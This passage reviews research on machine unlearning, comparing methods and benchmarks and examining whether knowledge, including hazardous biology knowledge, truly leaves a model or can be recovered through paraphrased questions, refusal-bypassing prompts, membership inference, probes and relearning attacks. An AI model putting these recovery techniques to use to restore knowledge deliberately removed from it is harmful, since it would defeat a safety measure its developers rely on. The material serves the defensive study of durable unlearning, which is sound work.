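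Several methods finished with a higher retained score than the original model, but this is poor evidence that they strengthened the retained knowledge. Even gradient ascent raised the score on both models. The score measures word overlap with a short reference answer. The researchers discarded every question the original models could not answer, so a starting score of 0.65 or 0.73 probably reflects differences in wording more than missing knowledge. Unlearning may have changed only how the models phrased their answers.

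Other results in the study are hard to reconcile with the perfect forgetting scores. After NEDS, Llama still gave the words of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. A model with such high probabilities should still produce many of those answers. Gradient ascent, which should lower this average, raised it to 0.995. The researchers attribute this run's poor results to catastrophic forgetting of the retained facts, but the probability of the answers about those facts rose as well.

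The test that replaced 80% of the neighbours with random entities, which seemed to show that the choice of neighbours hardly matters, has a similar problem. Even with the correct neighbours, the direct forgetting score was 0.062, below the original model's 0.074. If the model forgot little or nothing, there was little damage for the neighbours to prevent.

In a more informative test on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, the researchers trained NEDS on 3,000 examples from general-ability benchmarks instead of on neighbours. The score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while NPO kept 86.7 in the original RWKU study. NEDS also forgot more of the target, scoring 50.9 on it compared with 69.7 for NPO, so stronger removal explains part of the gap. The researchers attribute the drop to the close connection between the neighbours and the targets. The lack of training on neighbours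 is another likely cause, but they did not repeat the test with neighbours included.

GONE includes gradient ascent alone, and its closest baseline to fine-tuning alone is gradient descent. It provides no usable comparison between training on neighbours and training on random retained data at the same level of forgetting, and it does not test training on neighbours without forgetting.

### New questions about familiar topics

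A model can improve on rehearsed questions while getting worse at everything else. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SUITE to detect this. It covers four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

For each topic, Peleg and colleagues wrote 25 facts to forget. The model trains on direct and reversed questions about them. The test rewords those questions and adds indirect ones that never name the topic, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers to them reveals it.

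The retained questions cover 16 levels of distance from the target. The closest level concerns the same subject outside the forgotten event, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. Further levels cover the Columbia disaster, other space missions and more distant accidents. There are also three kinds of control:

- Questions with the same form but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.
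- Questions with a shared word but an unrelated meaning, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.
- General-knowledge questions.

The test questions on retained knowledge ask for different facts from the training questions, and the five most distant levels appear only in the test.

To see what older tests miss, Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a narrower set modelled on an earlier benchmark. The set contained only direct questions about the disaster and, from five nearby levels, questions the model should still be able to answer. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on reworded versions of the rehearsed questions with accuracy on new questions from the same levels.

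| Method | Rehearsed questions | New questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 |

GradDiff adds a retain term to gradient ascent, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. Both train on the true answers to the retained questions, as does NPO in this comparison. RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ are instead designed to preserve the original model's outputs or internal states.

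NPO nearly tripled accuracy on the questions it rehearsed but lost 15 points on new questions about the same topics. The model had learned answers it did not know before and lost other facts close to them, so testing only the rehearsed questions would give the false impression that unlearning had strengthened related knowledge. The methods that preserved the original outputs gained nothing on the rehearsed questions but lost little or nothing on the new ones. TOFU could not show this advantage because its answers were memorised.

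Testing with only direct questions also exaggerated forgetting. After RMU, the model revealed only 4% of the facts on direct questions, but 100% once the test included reversed and indirect ones. The removal was also tied to the word "Challenger". The model produced gibberish on all ten unrelated questions that contained it, but gave readable answers when the word was lowercase.

### What broader training data change

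Peleg and colleagues then trained the same model on SUITE's own data. These data add reversed questions to the forget set, and they add the closest level, several further levels and the three kinds of control to the retained questions. Each training set contains roughly 400 forget examples and a similar number of retained ones. The table gives the percentage of target facts that at least one question could still reveal, and the average accuracy on all the retained questions.

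| Method | Revealed, narrow data | Revealed, SUITE data | Retained, narrow data | Retained, SUITE data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO with retain term | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

For GradDiff, PDU and the two JensUn methods, broader data improved both forgetting and retention, so these comparisons do not need matching. GradDiff gained 21 points on retained knowledge, much more than most changes of method achieve. The effect was especially clear at the closest level. Training JensUn++ on the narrow data reduced accuracy there from 44% to zero, while training it on SUITE kept 36%. The test asked about facts that the training had not covered, so the protection extended at least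 somewhat beyond the rehearsed examples. (Each question at that level is worth four points, so small differences mean little.)

The experiment changes the forget questions and the retained questions together, and even the narrow set contains neighbours. It therefore shows that marking the boundary from several sides helps, but not how much each side contributes. Peleg and colleagues tested part of this by removing one kind of control at a time from JensUn++'s training data. Retained accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the questions of the same form, to 49.5% without the shared words and to 50.0% without general knowledge. The largest drop came from removing questions of the same form, which weakly supports Chang and Lee's view that the form of the question matters. Peleg and colleagues did not test removing the nearby topics, which would have measured the value of neighbours most directly.

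Pairing each forget question with a retained question in a similar format mainly improved forgetting. Without it, the share of facts the model still revealed rose from 4% to 40% with GradDiff and from 12% to 28% with NPO. Retained accuracy rose slightly for three methods and fell by two or three points for the JensUn methods. As in Bushipaka and colleagues' tests, better pairing does not reliably protect more of the retained knowledge.

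### Comparing methods at matched forgetting

Peleg and colleagues ran each method on the Challenger topic with several learning rates and loss weights, so runs that forgot about equally can be compared. Among the Llama runs that revealed at most 4% of the facts, the best retained accuracy was 50.5% for JensUn++, 49.8% for JensUn, 45.2% for GradDiff and 29.4% for NPO. No PDU run revealed less than 16% of the facts. One RMU run matched JensUn++'s retained accuracy of 50.5%, but it still revealed 96% of the facts.

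Two runs with the same forgetting score can differ in how much other knowledge the model keeps. With GradDiff, the model revealed none of the facts at either of the two highest learning rates, but retained accuracy fell from 41.4% at the lower rate to 39.7% at the higher one. Once a forgetting score reaches its limit, it can't measure any further removal, so it is better to compare methods at matching scores slightly above zero.

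JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions about the target. Half the time the refusal comes straight after the question, and otherwise it comes after part of the real answer. The second case was essential, because with only immediate refusals the model still revealed 48% of the facts, even though its training loss was close to zero. On retained questions, JensUn++ trains the model to match the original model's predictions. It also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither goal dominates.

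When JensUn++ and GradDiff were used to remove all four topics from Llama one after another, 3% of the target facts remained with JensUn++ and 38% with GradDiff. Accuracy on the most closely related knowledge fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with GradDiff. On the most distant topics, it fell from 57.2% to 54.6% with JensUn++ and to 47.0% with GradDiff. Both methods damaged closely related knowledge more than distant knowledge, but JensUn++ removed more of the target facts and did less damage at both levels.

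Retained accuracy occasionally exceeded the original model's. When JensUn++ removed the four topics together, retained accuracy on the three models tested ranged from 1.8 points below the original to 0.6 above. JensUn raised it from 48.6% to 51.4% on Qwen3.5-9B, although it trains on the original model's outputs, which contain no new answers. The rise could be due to chance, or the training may have improved the form of the answers by placing short sample answers before the questions.

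All the main SUITE runs combine removal with training on neighbours. The study includes no runs with gradient ascent alone, fine-tuning alone, gradient ascent with only random retained data, or neighbour training without forgetting. It therefore compares ways of using neighbours but provides less evidence about whether using them helps.

### Learning new answers instead of reversing the loss

Gradient ascent and NPO only make the old answer less likely, and they leave the model to find something else to say. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, instead fine-tune the model on harmless new answers. Their method works as follows:

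1. A second language model rewrites each forget question in four ways: with different wording, in a new context, with added noise, and with a changed logical form.
2. It writes a vague but relevant answer to each. A question about someone's email address might get the answer that fans can use ordinary electronic channels.
3. It checks that the answer reveals nothing private, and writes another if it does.
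4. It splits each answer into an opening and an ending, which gives the model a sentence to complete.
5. The original model trains on all of these, together with general questions and the benchmark's retain set.

The retain set contributes two terms, one for the true answers and one that keeps predictions close to the original model's. As in ordinary fine-tuning, every term lowers a loss, but the method does not count as fine-tuning removal here, because the model trains directly on the forget questions.

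Xu and colleagues measure forgetting as the share of answers that contain less than 30% of the key information or contradict the original answer. They measure retention as the share of answers to retained questions that contain more than 30% of the key information without a contradiction. Gibberish therefore counts as successful forgetting, so they also asked GPT-4o to rate fluency from one to five. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem, since a model that repeated the word "at" 128 times got an excellent score of 1.30.

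The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and tested deletion of private details about invented people from the KnowUnDo dataset, as well as the largest deletion in TOFU. In the table, GD means training on the true answers in the retained data, and KL means keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

| Dataset and method | Forgetting | Retention | Fluency, forget questions | Fluency, retained questions |
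|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KnowUnDo, original | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent + GD | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| NPO + GD | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 3.76 |
| NPO + KL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| ReLearn | 0.85 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| TOFU, original | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent + GD | 0.985 | 0.23 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| NPO + GD | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 3.80 |
| NPO + KL | 0.68 | 0.45 | 3.76 | 3.60 |
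| ReLearn | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

ReLearn forgot more than NPO + KL on both datasets, retained about twice as much or more, and produced more fluent text, so adjusting for forgetting could not reverse the result. The comparisons with gradient ascent and NPO + GD are less certain because those methods forgot more than ReLearn. With gentler settings, they might have forgotten somewhat less and retained much more.

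Three human raters gave ReLearn 4.30 out of five for forgetting and 4.90 for fluency. They gave a version of NPO 4.82 for forgetting but only 1.18 for fluency. Much of NPO's forgetting therefore consisted of unusable answers.

ReLearn lost five points of retention on TOFU but 24 on KnowUnDo. TOFU uses the same retained questions for training and testing, while KnowUnDo has a separate test set. The larger drop on KnowUnDo fits Peleg and colleagues' finding that rehearsal protects the questions it covers better than it protects nearby ones, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

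Xu and colleagues include only one of the five runs, gradient ascent with retained data, and they did not select that data for its closeness to the target. They did not test gradient ascent alone, fine-tuning alone, or training on neighbours with or without forgetting. ReLearn also had a data advantage because it trained on rewritten questions and general examples that the other methods lacked. Giving NPO the same data would show how much of the improvement comes from the new answers.

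Retention never exceeded the original model's. ReLearn scored slightly higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (19.6% against 19.0%), but slightly lower on the MMLU exam questions, so there is no sign of general improvement.

### Recovering facts that false training hid

Rezaei and colleagues test whether unlearning false information can restore a model's knowledge of the facts it displaced. They took 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata, changed many of them, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the false versions. They trained Llama-3-8B on these passages, which lowered its accuracy on the real facts, and then tried to make it unlearn the passages. If unlearning reverses the effect of the passages, the true answers should return.

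They tested gradient ascent, NPO, and a method they call KL, which moves the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from the corrupted model's. (Elsewhere in this section, KL refers to keeping retained predictions close to the original ones.) All three methods also trained on general web text, which contained no correct information about the 50 people, so any recovery came without a neighbour repair set.

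Most of the passages mixed false facts with true facts about unrelated things. The table gives accuracy on the real facts, which was 65.8% before training on the false ones.

| True facts per false fact | After false training | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
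| 4 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

In the five settings with mixed passages, NPO regained 82% to 94% of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent made the model worse in all five, and KL did in most of them. The results are clear evidence of restoration but not of strengthening, since no method exceeded the original accuracy of 65.8%.

In the setting with four true facts per false one, training on false facts had turned some of the model's answers from right to wrong. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of these questions, KL to 39% and gradient ascent to 21%. Gradient ascent replaced the false answer with a different wrong one 66% of the time. It also made the model fail 32% of the questions it had still answered correctly after the false training, compared with 4% for NPO.

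NPO can recover a fact without being trained on it because training on the false answer had not erased the fact. Suppose the corrupted model gives the false answer a probability of 70%, the true one 20% and all others 10%. If unlearning lowers the false answer to 7% and keeps the ratio between the other two, the true answer rises to 62%. Gradient ascent may begin in the same way, but it keeps making full-strength updates after the false answer has become unlikely, which could damage the weights that hold the true one. This account fits Rezaei and colleagues' measurements, in which both methods made the false answers less likely but gradient ascent moved probability to random alternatives.

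The same effect is harmful when the second most likely answer is also private. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model trained with NPO to forget an email address gave one that differed from it by a single letter.

KL did much better when the unlearning passages contained only the false facts, recovering 59% to 71% of the lost accuracy in the five mixed settings. This is presumably because it no longer unlearned the surrounding true statements. Gradient ascent also improved but still ended close to the corrupted model's accuracy or below it. Someone who can pick out the false sentences therefore has a wider choice of methods, though NPO worked about as well on the whole passages.

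Recovery also depended on how well the model had known each type of fact. NPO usually restored citizenship and spoken languages, which the original model knew well, but seldom restored causes of death or awards. Training on false facts had also lowered accuracy on the same types of fact for people that the training never mentioned. This suggests that it had partly changed how the model answered a type of question, as well as what it knew about each person. Changes in how the model answers may be easier to reverse.

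No method repaired the damage from a harsher form of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people, then trained the model on the resulting unrelated stories about each. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy was 32.4% after gradient ascent, 28.4% after KL and 31.2% after NPO. When the false training is this broad, a repair may need to supply the correct facts again.

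Of the five runs listed, the study included only gradient ascent with random retained data. The most important omission is fine-tuning by itself, because continued training on web text might have made some of the false facts fade without any unlearning. The study also did not test gradient ascent by itself, or neighbour training with or without forgetting. Correct facts played a small part, as the researchers used 100 of them to choose each method's settings. Adding true facts about related people to a run would show whether neighbour training can recover what NPO could not.

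## Checking that the repair has not restored what was removed

Training a model on facts close to the forget set can restore its knowledge of the forget set. In the linear model used earlier to explain damage, a repair step on a neighbour $x_a$ adds a multiple $c$ of its features to the weights. The neighbour's prediction rises by $c\lVert x_a\rVert^2$, and the prediction for the forget example $x_f$ rises by $c\langle x_f,x_a\rangle$. If both vectors have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the target regains 0.9 points for every point the neighbour regains. Repairing the neighbours that removal damages most therefore also restores the most of the target. Similarly, in the two-stage classifier repair, accuracy on the forget set rose under plain projection as the neighbours recovered.

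The repair may have restored the removed knowledge even if the forget score is still low, because knowledge can stay in the weights without appearing in the answers. Researchers look for this hidden knowledge with reworded questions, membership inference, measurements of internal representations and relearning tests.

### Paraphrased questions

The easiest check is to ask for the forgotten fact in different words. If the model answers correctly, it still has the knowledge. On SUITE, RMU seemed to have removed almost everything until the test included reversed and indirect questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which translated questions and prompts designed to bypass refusals also drew out forgotten answers.

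A wrong answer proves much less, because a model that fails every question can still recover the answers after brief further training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind ReLearn) tested language models whose performance had collapsed after unlearning. They used adversarial prompts, gave the models five examples from the forget set, and stored the weights at lower precision. None of these restored the lost performance, but brief further training did.

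### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to predict whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so the simplest attacks use confidence as each example's score. Results are usually summarised by the AUC, the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

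The test suits requests to delete individual records. It is less informative about the removal of a whole class, because a model can still recognise horses even when no one can tell which photographs of horses it was trained on. Gao and colleagues leave the test out of their class-deletion experiments.

For language models, a common version scores a text $x$ by its least predictable words:

$$\frac{1}{|I_k(x)|}\sum_{i\in I_k(x)}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

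where $I_k(x)$ contains the $k$% of words to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. Xu and colleagues found that this score can be badly misleading. Before unlearning, it separated forget texts from retained texts with an AUC of 70.8%. After 100 successive deletions by gradient ascent at a high learning rate, the AUC was 26.1%, and brief retraining on the forget set raised it to 74.5%. That looks like a full recovery, but the model's accuracy on the forget set was only 2.1%, compared with 78.9% originally. Xu and colleagues suggest that probabilities recover faster on the forget texts than on the retained ones, which recreates a gap between them even in a ruined model. The 26.1% is not a sign of good forgetting either, since an attacker could reverse the ranking and separate the texts about as well as before.

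Stronger attacks estimate the expected result for each example separately. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) used one called U-LiRA. They trained 16 extra classifiers, put each deleted example in the training data of half of them, and applied the same unlearning method to all 16. The confidence levels of these classifiers help show whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained reference on each deleted example.

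When the researchers deleted individual photographs from CIFAR-100, this attack and ordinary accuracy ranked two methods in opposite orders. SalUn left accuracy on the deleted photographs at 74.9%, close to the retrained model's 69.5%, but the attack reached an AUC of 89.45%. Their own method, LwU, left accuracy at 95.6%, with an AUC of 55.1%. The low AUC does not prove clean removal, because LwU's accuracy on the deleted photographs is 26 percentage points above the retrained model's, so the two models clearly differ. Xu and colleagues also note that attacks of this kind are often impractical for large language models because they need many extra models.

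### Internal representations

Gao and colleagues used a linear probe to look for knowledge that remains in a classifier's internal features. They froze each unlearned classifier and trained a new final layer on its features, using labelled pictures of every class, including the deleted ones. If the probe recognises a deleted class, the features still separate it from the others.

They found that many methods mainly disconnect the old final layer from the features of the deleted class. Changing only that layer brought accuracy on the class close to zero while preserving accuracy on the others. The table shows percent accuracy on the deleted classes for the model's own answers and for the probe.

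| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: answers | Probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: answers | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 5.5 | 56.9 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 | 57.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 9.7 | 61.1 |

The retrained model never saw the deleted class, yet a probe could identify 77.4% of that class's pictures using features the model had learned from other classes. A high probe score therefore shows that knowledge remains only if it exceeds the retrained model's score. On CIFAR-10, models unlearned with random labels or UNSIR exceeded that score, but those unlearned with gradient ascent or SCRUB did not. When Gao and colleagues deleted one class from CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe score was 85.2%,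 higher than that of the original model or any unlearned one.

The Tiny-ImageNet results are much better evidence of leftover knowledge, because every method scored at least 24 points above the reference. UNSIR is the most relevant method because it ends with a repair step. Gao and colleagues did not probe it before that step, so the repair may have restored the features, or the noise that UNSIR adds first may never have removed them.

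### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. It needs a control, because any model can learn the forget set if trained on it. One option is to give the retrained reference the same training, and another is to train on data that do not contain the answers.

To test relearning, Xu and colleagues had Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and code in 100 successive requests. They then briefly trained it on all the deleted material. The table gives its accuracy in percent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

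| Removal method | Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 3.6 | 81.2 | 3.1 | 65.1 |
| NPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
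| Gradient ascent with retain term | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 9.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

At the lower learning rate, gradient ascent seemed to destroy the model, but relearning restored nearly everything. The recovery on the forget set could partly be new learning, but the relearning data did not include the retain set, so most of what the model knew about that set must have survived in the weights. The retain term made almost no difference to the collapse or the recovery.

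At six times the learning rate, the two versions of gradient ascent permanently damaged both the target knowledge and everything else. Xu and colleagues classify forgetting as reversible or irreversible, and as catastrophic if it also ruins retained knowledge. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible and leaves retained knowledge intact. They did not see this in their main experiments, where relearning on as little as a tenth of the forget set could restore performance.

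Measurements of the model's internal states fit this pattern. Xu and colleagues averaged the activations in each layer and measured how far unlearning moved them along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. With gradient ascent at the lower rate, relearning reduced the average distance from 11.5 to 1.4. At the higher rate, it reduced the distance only from 133.2 to 104.6. A large distance before relearning might be a sign of permanent damage, although the error ranges across four runs were wide.

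One combination of methods may have achieved lasting, targeted removal. It used gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, which updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 37.8%, and training on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. But this test did not include relearning on the forget set, so the removal may not be permanent. Unlearning also damaged other knowledge, lowering accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points.

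Several relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning might improve a model's representations. But the relearned models had received extra training on the forget set, and Xu and colleagues did not compare them with an original model given the same training.

### When harmless data bring the target back

Benign relearning is the return of forgotten knowledge after training on data that do not contain it. Researchers had mostly attributed it to data on the same topic as the forgotten material, but Yoon and colleagues argue that similarity in form matters more.

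They used TOFU's invented writers and removed everything about ten of them from a Llama model. They then tested the model by asking for each writer's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. They compared two datasets for the further training. The topical set contained other questions about the same ten writers, many of which included the forgotten name. The syntactic set contained requests for the full names of different writers, whom the model was supposed to remember.

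To measure how similar two questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ were in form, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The syntactic set scored 0.4513 on average against the target questions, and the topical set 0.2349.

After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, training on the syntactic set brought back more names than training on the topical set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topical set recovered no names even with long training, while the syntactic set recovered some after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on the syntactic set could restore them completely. The names are invented and do not appear in that set, so they must have remained in the model's weights.

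Yoon and colleagues also repeated tests from BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that topic was the main cause of recovery. BLUR's tests trained on each dataset for one pass, so larger sets produced more updates. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the number of updates and scored each set at its best step, most of the advantage of topical data disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even training on the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much removed knowledge as training on passages about the character.

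This matters for repair because the syntactic set, drawn from TOFU's retain set, is the kind of data one would rehearse to protect questions that share a form with the forget set. The danger is probably greatest when the repair comes after the forgetting, with nothing to suppress the target again. SUITE's training data mixed such questions with the forget questions, but SUITE was tested only by asking the model questions, so its results do not show whether further training would bring the target facts back.

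Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget questions in many forms before unlearning, so that removal does not depend on one sentence pattern. They report that this reduces benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and preserves more of the model's general ability.

### The case for not breaking related knowledge

If repair can bring the target back, it may be better to avoid the damage. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on eight months of small experiments, argues for this. When the researchers made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, so they suspected the model was mostly losing its understanding of the English word "capital".

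That would explain why such forgetting is easy to reverse. Reteaching the model Italy's capital also restores the meaning of "capital", which lets the model recall Paris again. Yoon and colleagues' results have a similar explanation if unlearning mainly broke the model's ability to answer questions about full names. The progress report adds that retraining on a retain set is expensive and never finds all the damage, because the original weights came from very expensive training.

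The researchers' remedy, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only if unlearning and training on retained examples would move it in the same direction. If unlearning would lower weights A and B and raise C, while training on retained examples would lower A and raise B and C, the method changes only A and C. They combined it with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model keeps relearning the target so that unlearning can find what is still hidden. They report that the combination outperformed TAR, the best earlier method they tested, by 40%.

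A commenter objected that the ordinary method in one of the researchers' comparisons had lost a lot of general ability, and that better settings should have prevented most of the loss. One of the researchers replied that gentler settings would help but make training much longer, and that the comparison was better understood as showing how much computation each method needs. That claim is narrower than saying repair cannot work. Like repair, Disruption Masking depends on a sample of retained examples.

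### How RepSelect removes shared components

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) pursues the same idea without a retain set. It first examined the activations that texts about hazardous biology produce in a Llama model. The 50 directions in which these activations varied most also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on retained text. When projected onto the model's vocabulary, such directions corresponded to general words like "virus" and "the". Directions with less variation responded to specialised laboratory concepts.

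Existing methods put 33% to 41% of their weight changes into the top 50 directions, and a simulated attacker who fine-tuned the model on the forget set put 34% there. Unlearning therefore damaged what the two kinds of text share, and the attacker's training repaired the same directions.

RepSelect removes most of the shared part from the update:

1. It trains a small add-on to the model for one pass on the forget set, so that the unwanted behaviour is fully active. The add-on is used only to compute the update.
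2. It goes through the forget set once and adds up the gradients for gradient ascent, without changing the model's own weights.
3. For each block of weights, it finds the 512 strongest directions in the combined gradient.
4. It shrinks the update along those directions, most of all along the strongest.
5. It applies what remains in a single step, scaled to stay within a limit on damage to general text.

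For an activation vector $a$, the fourth step gives

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle v_i$$

where $v_i$ is one of the directions, $\lambda_i$ measures its strength and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the 512. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 1% of its component, while the weakest keeps all of it. RepSelect treats the gradients flowing back from the layer's output in the same way.

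Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on four language models. They stopped training once predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.01, which limited every method to the same small amount of damage. In the biology test, the models unlearned 189 questions. A simulated attacker then trained them on paraphrases of 94 of those questions, and the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the right answers on the other 95. The attacker had not trained them on those 95 questions, so this is a better test of hidden knowledge than retraining on the whole forget set.

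After the attack, RepSelect's reduction in that probability was 8 to 50 times as large as that of NPO, the best alternative. In a second test, where the tendency to remove was giving abusive answers about animals, it was 4 to 15 times as large. Scores on the MMLU exam questions stayed within one or two points of the original model's.

This is strong evidence that the choice of direction affects how long forgetting lasts, but the comparison puts repair methods at a disadvantage. The ratios are so large partly because the other methods achieved little within the allowance. On Gemma, one of the four models, none of them removed a meaningful amount of the biology knowledge. Stopping training at the first sign of damage also excludes any method that erases first and repairs later. Sondej and colleagues measured damage mainly on general text and exam questions, so their results do not directly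 show that RepSelect protects harmless biology better than a neighbour repair would.

### What masked repair achieved

Vahedifar and colleagues offer the best defence of repair with LwU, a method for classifiers that keep learning new classes while deleting old ones. LwU first measures how much each weight matters to the retained and the deleted data. It resets the weights that matter mainly to the deleted data, and applies gradient ascent to those that matter to both after projecting out the direction that would affect the retain loss. It then repairs the model by training it towards the original model's outputs on a sample of retained data, with the deleted class masked out.

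If $q(c\mid x)$ is the original model's probability for class $c$ and $F$ is the set of deleted classes, the repair target for each remaining class is

$$\frac{q(c\mid x)}{1-\sum_{c'\in F}q(c'\mid x)}$$

and the target for every deleted class is zero. In the earlier example of a donkey that the original model rates as 60% donkey, 30% horse and 10% deer, masking "horse" gives 86% donkey and 14% deer. The repair no longer teaches the model to answer "horse", although the balance between donkey and deer still comes from a model that trained on horses.

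After repair on a version of CIFAR-100 split into five successive tasks, accuracy was zero on the deleted class and 73.14% on the retained classes. The U-LiRA attack had an AUC of 48.36 ± 5.44%, indistinguishable from chance. Repair can therefore leave a deleted class forgotten, at least by these two measures.

The mask was essential in a similar test on CIFAR-10. The model recognised 5.8% of images from the deleted class after the masked repair, compared with 95.0% when the repair used the original outputs unmasked. Without any repair, it recognised 96.0%, so the masked repair caused most of the forgetting. This is expected because the masked repair trains the model never to give the deleted answer, but a model can learn to avoid an answer without losing the knowledge behind it.

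Vahedifar and colleagues checked for this in ordinary class deletions by training each model for one pass on the deleted class and an equal number of retained pictures. The table gives accuracy on the deleted class and the result of a simpler membership attack, both in percent.

| Data and network | Version | After unlearning | Membership attack | After relearning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Retrained reference | 0.0 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
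| | LwU without repair | 11.8 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| | LwU | 0.0 | 51.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Retrained reference | 0.0 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| | LwU without repair | 36.2 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| | LwU | 0.0 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Retrained reference | 0.0 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| | LwU without repair | 9.7 | 50.2 | 93.0 |
| | LwU | 0.0 | 48.9 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, LwU passed the accuracy and membership tests, but one pass of training restored more than 90% accuracy on the deleted class. The retrained model stayed at zero after the same training, so LwU had hidden the class rather than removed it. On CIFAR-100, the class did not return. Relearning was shorter there, because a CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many pictures, but it still restored the class when LwU ran without the repair. Masked repair therefore seems to have made the forgetting more durable on CIFAR-100.

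These results do not settle the question for language models, because masking needs a separate output for whatever the model should forget. A classifier has one for "horse", but a language model has none for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Masking the word "Paris" would stop the model from using it in any context, and the model could still reveal the fact by describing the city.

Deleting one kind of picture from a class that the model keeps is a closer parallel, because there is no label to mask. LwU did poorly at this on CIFAR-100, where the small network still recognised 50.0% of the deleted pictures and ResNet-18 recognised 74.3%, compared with 23.3% and 24.0% after retraining. Vahedifar and colleagues attribute this to the deleted pictures sharing almost all their important weights with the rest of the class. Even in their continual-learning tests, only 0.06% of the weights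 mattered mainly to the deleted data. Facts in a language model probably share weights at least as much.

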